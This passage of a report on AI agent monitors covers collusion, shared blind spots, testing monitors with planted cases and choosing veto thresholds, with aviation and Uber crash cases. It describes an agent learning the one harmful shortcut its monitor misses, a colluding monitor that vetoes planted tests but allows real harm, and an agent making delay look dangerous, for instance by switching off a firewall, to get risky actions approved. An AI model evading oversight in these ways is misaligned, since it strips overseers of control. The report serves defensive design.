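Training an agent against its monitor can produce the same result as collusion without any cooperation from the monitor. Suppose an agent uses ten harmful shortcuts equally often and the monitor detects nine of them, so the miss rate is 10%. If training rewards the agent for finishing tasks with the monitor switched on, only the undetected shortcut earns a reward. If the agent ends up using only that shortcut, the miss rate rises to 100%, although the monitor has not changed.

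### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio and colleagues would remove the motive for collusion by using a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The predictor would then not favor any outcome, so the agent would have nothing to offer it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over several decisions.

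This is a good argument against long-running collusion, but it is weaker for a single veto. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. An agent trying to delete a database may need the monitor to make only one small error. If the threshold is 1% and the true probability of harm is 2%, an estimate of 0.9% lets the command through.

The argument excludes cases with more than one predictor, but a company that built an agent around such a predictor could end up with one copy proposing actions and another judging them. It also excludes hostile queries, which an untrusted agent may send to its monitor.

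The company could also accidentally give the predictor an incentive to veto less, if it kept replacing monitors that annoy users with ones that veto less often. Even without such an incentive, a monitor can make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Which remedies are worth the cost

Buying the monitor from a different developer probably reduces shared errors less than people expect. In the two sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues studied, the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers was only 2 and 7 percentage points higher when they came from the same company, other things being equal. Most of the agreement remained when the companies were different. A different developer is still a sensible choice if its monitor is equally good, and it makes the monitor and agent less likely to share a hidden goal.

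Giving the monitor different information may help more than using a different model. In the example of the unrecorded dependency, a second model with the same records would probably make the same mistake. A log of the files the accounts software opens could reveal the dependency even to a mediocre monitor. Different training data would help similarly if it included failures absent from the agent's training data, such as those described in the company's own incident reports.

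Limiting communication between the agent and the monitor helps prevent both collusion and persuasion. Designers can remove the agent's text from the monitor's input and keep context from trusted sources, as in Claude Code. The monitor can also keep its explanations for vetoes short, though the agent may then need more attempts to find an acceptable action.

A small, verified program provides the strongest protection against the few harms that a simple rule can describe. A company can use one to block those harms and a language model to judge everything else. The program has no goals and cannot be persuaded, so it keeps working even if the language model and the agent share every blind spot. It should not depend on either of them for its inputs.

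The remaining remedy is to test the monitor by planting harmful proposals among the ones it ordinarily reviews. These should resemble the agent's own mistakes as closely as possible, so the best source is harmful proposals that the agent has made in a simulator or in tasks that people have reviewed in full. The testers must find the agent's harmful proposals without the monitor's help, because a collection of past vetoes leaves out everything the monitor missed.

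A small number of planted cases can expose a large correlated failure. A monitor that misses 1% of an agent's harmful proposals would miss three or more out of 20 only about once in 1,000 tests, while one that misses half would almost certainly do so. Three or more misses would therefore show that the true rate is well above 1%, although 20 cases are far too few to confirm a rate that low.

Planted cases are less reliable for detecting collusion. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A monitor colluding with the agent could therefore veto the planted cases and allow the real ones. Testers can make this harder by planting cases that look like everyday work and by having people review a sample of the actions the monitor allowed. But a good result would still be weaker evidence of honesty than of competence, so it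 is better to remove the motives for collusion before the monitor is deployed.

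## Choosing the probability at which to veto

A company with an accurate monitor still has to decide how much risk to accept. A threshold that is too low interrupts so much harmless work that people switch the monitor off or stop reading its warnings, while one that is too high lets through the accidents the monitor was meant to prevent. The best threshold depends on how severe the harm would be, how much is lost when the monitor vetoes an action, and how dangerous the fallback is.

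### A threshold from costs

Suppose that losing an online shop's orders would cost L = $1,000,000, and that each veto costs v = $50 in delay and staff time. The fallback is a pause until somebody looks, and it leads to the same loss with probability h = 0.00001. If the action's harm probability is p, allowing it costs pL on average, and vetoing it costs v + hL. The monitor should therefore veto when

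p > h + v/L

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.00001 + 0.00005 = 0.00006, or six in 100,000. A threshold of 1% would be right only if each veto cost almost $10,000.

The same shop needs different thresholds in different situations:

| Situation | L | v | h | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working day | $1,000,000 | $50 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 |
| Night, with nobody to answer until morning | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00201 |
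| A recent backup limits the loss | $20,000 | $50 | 0.00001 | 0.00251 |
| A pause would interrupt a database move | $1,000,000 | $50 | 0.001 | 0.00105 |
| The loss would ruin the company | $100,000,000 | $50 | 0.00001 | 0.0000105 |

In the last row, L is a hundred times higher than on an ordinary day, but the threshold falls only to about a sixth of its ordinary value, because it can never go below h. At probabilities below h, a veto causes more harm than it prevents. For the gravest harms, only a better fallback can justify a stricter threshold.

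Using the formula also requires a monitor that can tell a probability of 0.00005 from one of 0.00007, and few can. By the rule in the section on testing, it takes about 50,000 trials without harm to show that a group of actions does harm less than 0.00006 of the time. The monitor's estimates may easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so there is little point in debating whether L is $1,000,000 or $1,200,000.

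### Many small risks

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, each with a harm probability just under 0.00006, so the monitor allows all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99994¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%. As in the slot-machine experiment, the chance is this high even if every estimate is right.

The figure depends on how the risks are related. If a single hidden fault would make either every action harmful or none of them, the chance of a loss is 0.006%. If at most one action could do harm, it is 60%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same two limits, the largest single risk and the sum of the risks, to analyse an agent's whole run. The sum is the cautious choice when nobody knows how the risks are related.

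By the formula's standard, a 45% chance of losing $1,000,000 is acceptable because allowing the 10,000 actions costs the same on average as vetoing them all. Allowing them costs an average of $600,000, while vetoing them costs $500,000 in delays and $100,000 in harm from the fallback. Under the formula, a loss of $1,000,000 is exactly as bad as 20,000 vetoes. A large retailer might accept that, but a small shop that would go bankrupt from the loss should not, and neither should a company that has promised its customers a limit on the total risk.

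A company can set a risk budget. The monitor adds up the harm probabilities of the actions it has allowed and vetoes any action that would take the total over the budget. Suppose the budget for moving a database is 0.001. The monitor allows an action with a harm probability of 0.0003 at the start of the move, but vetoes the same action once the total has reached 0.0008. Heck and colleagues explain that a limit on total risk makes each decision depend on history. They also proved that no shield can enforce such a limit without stopping some acceptable agents.

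A budget limits the total risk, but it can be a poor way to reduce harm. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 actions each, in which a controller could run an action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. Serious harm occurred in 7.0% of tasks without a budget and 11.8% with one, for the same amount of computing. Once the budget had run out, the controller used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

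A monitor prevents the most harm with a given number of vetoes if it vetoes the riskiest actions wherever they occur, which means using the same threshold throughout. A budget instead makes the monitor lenient early and strict late. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the budget, because the controller with a budget sent only 4.3% of actions to people for approval, compared with 8.7% for the controller without one. Still, a budget seems most useful as an emergency stop on top of an ordinary threshold.

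A budget also needs cautious estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that a budget limits expected harm if the estimate for each action is never below the true risk. Calibrated estimates can be too low for some actions, and an agent that favours those actions can exceed the budget in true expected harm while the running total of estimates is still small.

### Where acceptable levels come from

Aviation has used numerical limits for decades. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these guidelines for failures of systems on large aircraft:

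| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About one in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About one in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About one in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion |

The last figure comes from work on Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Analysing all the hazards at once proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share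 of that limit, one per billion flight hours.

The famous number is therefore one share of a risk budget that regulators derived from the accident rate of their time. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. It warns that the number isn't a target for the accident rate, and that meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The rules also generally forbid designs in which a single failure, however improbable, could cause a catastrophe. A system whose only safeguard against an agent causing a catastrophe was a language model would break this rule.

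As of December 2026, no regulator or leading AI laboratory appears to have published a comparable limit for the actions of AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their monitors, but an error rate isn't a limit on acceptable harm. Research papers use round numbers as examples. *CORA* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that operate phones, suggests a user could choose a limit of 1% for harmful actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 independent actions has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once.

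The limit is also looser than it sounds, because the average in *CORA*'s formula counts blocked actions as harmless. If the monitor blocks nine actions out of ten, a 1% limit permits harm in 10% of the actions that go ahead.

A company could follow the Concorde method instead. Suppose staff mistakes lose the shop's orders once in ten years, and the owners will let the agent increase that risk by a tenth, or 0.01 losses a year. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a year that could lose orders, their average risk can be at most 0.00001. This is a sixth of the threshold derived from costs. It also equals the fallback's own risk, so vetoing an action at that level would not prevent any losses. To keep the added risk below 0.01 losses a year, the owners would need a safer fallback or fewer risky actions.

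### When most vetoes are wrong

In the report's first worked example, one proposal in 10,000 was harmful, and under 1% of the vetoes were correct. A person who reviewed 20 of those vetoes a day would see a correct one about once every six working days. For half the vetoes to be correct, the false veto rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

People tend to stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false, which is known as alarm fatigue. It can make a stricter monitor less safe. The following figures are invented, and apply to a million proposals of which 100 are harmful:

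| | Stricter monitor | Looser monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals missed | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful proposals vetoed | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless proposals vetoed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Justified vetoes that reviewers overrule | 45 (half) | 4 (one in twenty) |
| Harmful proposals that go ahead | 55 | 24 |

The stricter monitor misses half as many harmful proposals, but more than twice as many of them go ahead because its reviewers have stopped paying attention. Nobody can calculate this effect in advance, so a company has to measure how its reviewers behave, for instance by planting a few harmful proposals among the vetoes they review.

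Organisations can also give up on an alarm, as the F-16 pilot expected his colleagues to do after one needless pull-up. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hillside on Guam while approaching the airport at night. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died.

A warning system in Guam's radar computer was supposed to alert an air traffic controller whenever an aircraft descended below a safe altitude. The local control centre had asked for software to suppress these alerts as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alarms, and the FAA's regional office had approved it. From February 1995, the system gave alerts only in a one-mile-wide ring starting 54 nautical miles from the radar, less than 4% of the area it originally covered. FAA inspectors noted this in 1995 but didn't require anyone to fix it, and their April 1997 report didn't mention it.

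FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the conclusions of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash. If the controllers' warning system had not been suppressed, it would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact, early enough for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill. The board mainly blamed the crew and listed the suppressed system as a contributing factor. The aircraft's own ground-proximity warning system was working, and the first officer called for abandoning the approach, but the captain didn't react properly to either.

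The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, once technicians had adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, and work to reduce them continued. So the FAA had had an alternative to suppressing nearly every alert, although it required more work.

### A delay to suppress false alarms

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

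| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The system repeatedly changes its classification, and each time it discards her earlier positions |
| 1.5 | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision with a bicycle that it can no longer steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
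| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator took over if necessary. But the system did not warn her that the delay had begun, and she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

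A rough calculation shows how much the one-second delay mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking then at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. If it had braked equally hard after the delay, it would still have hit her at about 37 miles per hour. The actual impact speed was about 39 miles per hour. These figures overstate the benefit of braking because they assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, whereas the system limited how suddenly braking could increase.

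The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable while a system is still under development and likely to produce false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking merely to reduce the damage. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, to avoid possible radar interference, so the operator was the only remaining protection.

In terms of the cost formula, Uber treated unnecessary braking as costly and assumed that its fallback, the operator, was reliable. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, but this one had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails. The fallback can therefore become riskier as the agent improves, and a value of h measured with attentive operators will be too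 low.

The F-16's collision avoidance system also waits to limit unnecessary interventions, but it acts while its recovery can still work, whereas Uber's delay began when there was almost no time left. Uber later removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. It had also improved the car's detection of pedestrians, so this doesn't prove the delay was always unnecessary. In a simulation of the crash, the improved software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

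### Choosing a cut-off from recorded tasks

The cost formula needs accurate probabilities, but conformal risk control, a statistical method, can work with any score as long as the monitor vetoes higher-scoring actions first. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a monitor that stops the agent at the first action with a score above a cut-off.

The company first collects a calibration set, which consists of recorded tasks that the agent carried out without a monitor, preferably in a simulator. It also defines a loss. The simplest is 1 if the agent did harm before the monitor would have stopped it, and 0 otherwise. It then replays every task with each possible cut-off and adds up the losses. With n tasks and an acceptable rate of harm α, it chooses the highest cut-off for which

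(1 + total loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next task as if it were certain to end in harm. Suppose there are 999 recorded tasks and the acceptable rate is 1%:

| Cut-off | Tasks with harm before the stop | Left-hand side of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 17 | 1.8% |

The company chooses 0.6. The method guarantees that the chance of harm in the next task is at most 1%, averaged over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The chance may be higher with the set the company did collect, and harm may occur in more than 1% of any one month's tasks.

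The guarantee also assumes that the next task resembles the recorded ones, as if all of them were drawn at random from the same pool. This assumption can fail when the agent is updated, an attacker changes tactics, or a veto lets the agent try again. Yu and colleagues point out that retries and warnings change what the agent does next, so the old recordings no longer show what would happen. Their guarantee therefore covers monitors that stop the agent and hand over the task, but monitors in coding agents usually let the agent continue.

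Guaranteeing a very low rate of harm takes a lot of data. The left-hand side can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.00006 per task takes nearly 17,000 recorded tasks, with no harm in any of them at the chosen cut-off. A stronger guarantee takes even more data. Zhang and colleagues used a method whose limit holds with 90% confidence for the particular data collected. With 40,000 simulated records, they couldn't certify an average loss below about 1.4%, although the true figure was under 0.5%.

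The loss used to calibrate the veto threshold also matters. If an agent leaks private data in one of the 50 steps it takes in a task, only 2% of its steps are harmful, but the task has still ended in a leak. Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated office tasks in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent, using 984 recorded runs from each of two small models. A monitor calibrated on the share of harmful steps stayed within its limit, but in three of four comparisons harm occurred in the same share of tasks as without a monitor (13.3% in two comparisons and 22.5% in the third).

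Monitors calibrated on harm per task kept average harm below the limit, but at the strictest limits they stopped almost every task. At intermediate limits, the agent completed more tasks when the monitor was given only the earlier steps connected to the proposed action. A random selection of the same number of steps worked about as well, so most of the gain at those limits came from giving this particular monitor fewer steps.

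### Two thresholds

A monitor with two thresholds allows actions whose estimated probability of harm is below the lower one, vetoes those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person or a slower check. With only one threshold, it would have to allow or veto even the most uncertain actions.

In the shop's ordinary case, a veto costs $60 on average, including the fallback's risk. Suppose a slower review costs $2, misses 10% of harmful actions and never stops a harmless one. Reviewing an action with harm probability p then costs about 2 + 0.1pL, and the cheapest choice is:

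| Harm probability | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0000022 | Allow |
| 0.0000022 to 0.00058 | Review |
| Above 0.00058 | Veto |

The upper threshold is nearly ten times the single threshold of 0.00006, so the monitor vetoes far fewer actions outright. At 0.00006, where allowing and vetoing both cost $60, a review costs about $8.

The middle band is useful only if the check is good. Suppose the company asks a member of staff, at a cost of $10, and that person misses about 86% of dangerous actions, the same share as the paid testers in Anthropic's study. Asking is then cheaper than allowing the action only if the probability of harm is above 0.000071, and cheaper than vetoing it only if the probability is below 0.000058. No probability meets both conditions, so the company should never ask. A wider band also sends reviewers more cases, which makes them less attentive, so an upper threshold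 that works for ten cases a day may fail for a hundred.

The type of check should also suit the action. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the controller could test reversible actions in a sandbox and send serious irreversible ones to a person. When it could only verify actions, serious harm rose from 7.0% to 15.5% of tasks with the same amount of computation. A simpler rule multiplied each action's probability of failure by the severity of its consequences and gave the strongest checks to the actions that scored highest. This reduced serious harm to 5.8% of tasks but needed 45% more human approvals. Because the researchers assumed how well each check would work, their results are useful for comparing rules for allocating checks, but not for predicting how much harm those rules would prevent in practice.

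### When doing nothing is dangerous

A fixed threshold doesn't account for the risk of harm after a veto. In the earlier example of the insecure server, a threshold of 1% blocked a patch that would have cut the risk of theft from 10% to 2%. The cost formula allows the patch because h is 0.1, which puts the threshold above 10%.

This works only if the monitor estimates h for the current situation. Yu and colleagues count a task that the monitor stops before the first action as harmless, and ignore what happens after any stop. That is reasonable for an agent summarising emails, but not for one that has closed the shop to move its database. A risk budget has the same weakness if it runs out halfway through the move. The monitor should therefore set aside enough of the budget to finish or reverse a task before the agent begins it.

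Raising the threshold when inaction is dangerous also gives the agent a way to get risky actions approved. It could claim that a delay would be disastrous, or make a delay disastrous by first switching off a firewall. The monitor therefore needs its own evidence about the danger of waiting. When the risks of acting and waiting are both high and nearly equal, the monitor's estimates will rarely be good enough to choose between them, so a person should make the decision if there is time.

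### Who should set the number

Engineers can estimate p and h, but L and the acceptable level of total risk are judgements about what matters and to whom. The people who lose out from vetoes are often not those who would suffer the harm. Suppose losing the orders costs the shop's customers $900,000 and the shop itself $100,000. If the shop counts only its own loss, its threshold is 0.00051 instead of 0.00006, more than eight times as high.

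On Guam, the control centre that received the nuisance alarms asked to have them suppressed, while the passengers bore the risk. In Arizona, Uber chose its own delay, and no federal safety standard for automated driving applied. The NTSB later recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments, and that the regulators judge whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. It also recommended that Arizona require an approved plan for managing risk before allowing testing.

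A similar division would make sense for AI agents. A company can choose the threshold for losses that fall only on itself. Where others could suffer serious harm, a regulator or another body that answers to those people should set the limit on total risk, and the company should have to show that its threshold keeps the agent within that limit. Loosening the threshold to reduce false vetoes should require approval from someone who doesn't have to deal with those vetoes. The change should also expire unless the approver renews it, since the temporary suppression on Guam had lasted two and a half years when Flight 801 crashed.
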